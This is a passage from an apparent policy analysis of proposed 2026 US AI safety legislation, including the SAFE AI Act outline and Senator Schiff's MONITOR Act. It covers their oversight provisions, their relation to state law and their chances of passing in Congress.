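Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. They were still asking experts for comments and coordinating with the committees in charge, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office. Maloy praised the plan partly because it "leaves room for Utah and other states" to write their own safeguards, so at least one Republican supports federal rules without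 demanding that they preempt state law.

The draft would also let a federal testing center limit how fast a company's models may grow in ability and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. None of the 2023 licensing proposals explicitly went that far, although CAIP's top tier might have had a similar effect.

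Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had asked in September whether Congress was asleep at the wheel. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he compared Congress's inaction on AI with its failure to regulate social media. His MONITOR Act comes closest to what Altman described in May 2023. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law.

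Only some of the explanations for 2023 apply to these bills. The lack of bill text is no longer a problem. But the White House has again acted on its own, this time by giving developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, and members who would rather not vote can point to that as they could once point to Biden's order. Time is also as short as it was for S. 5616, since Schiff announced his bill 31 days before the 119th Congress ends.

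Democrats will control Congress from January and can schedule hearings and markups on any of these bills they reintroduce. They will still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and the signature of President Trump, whose June order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. The three bills that leave state laws alone have only one Republican sponsor among them, on the SAFE AI Act.
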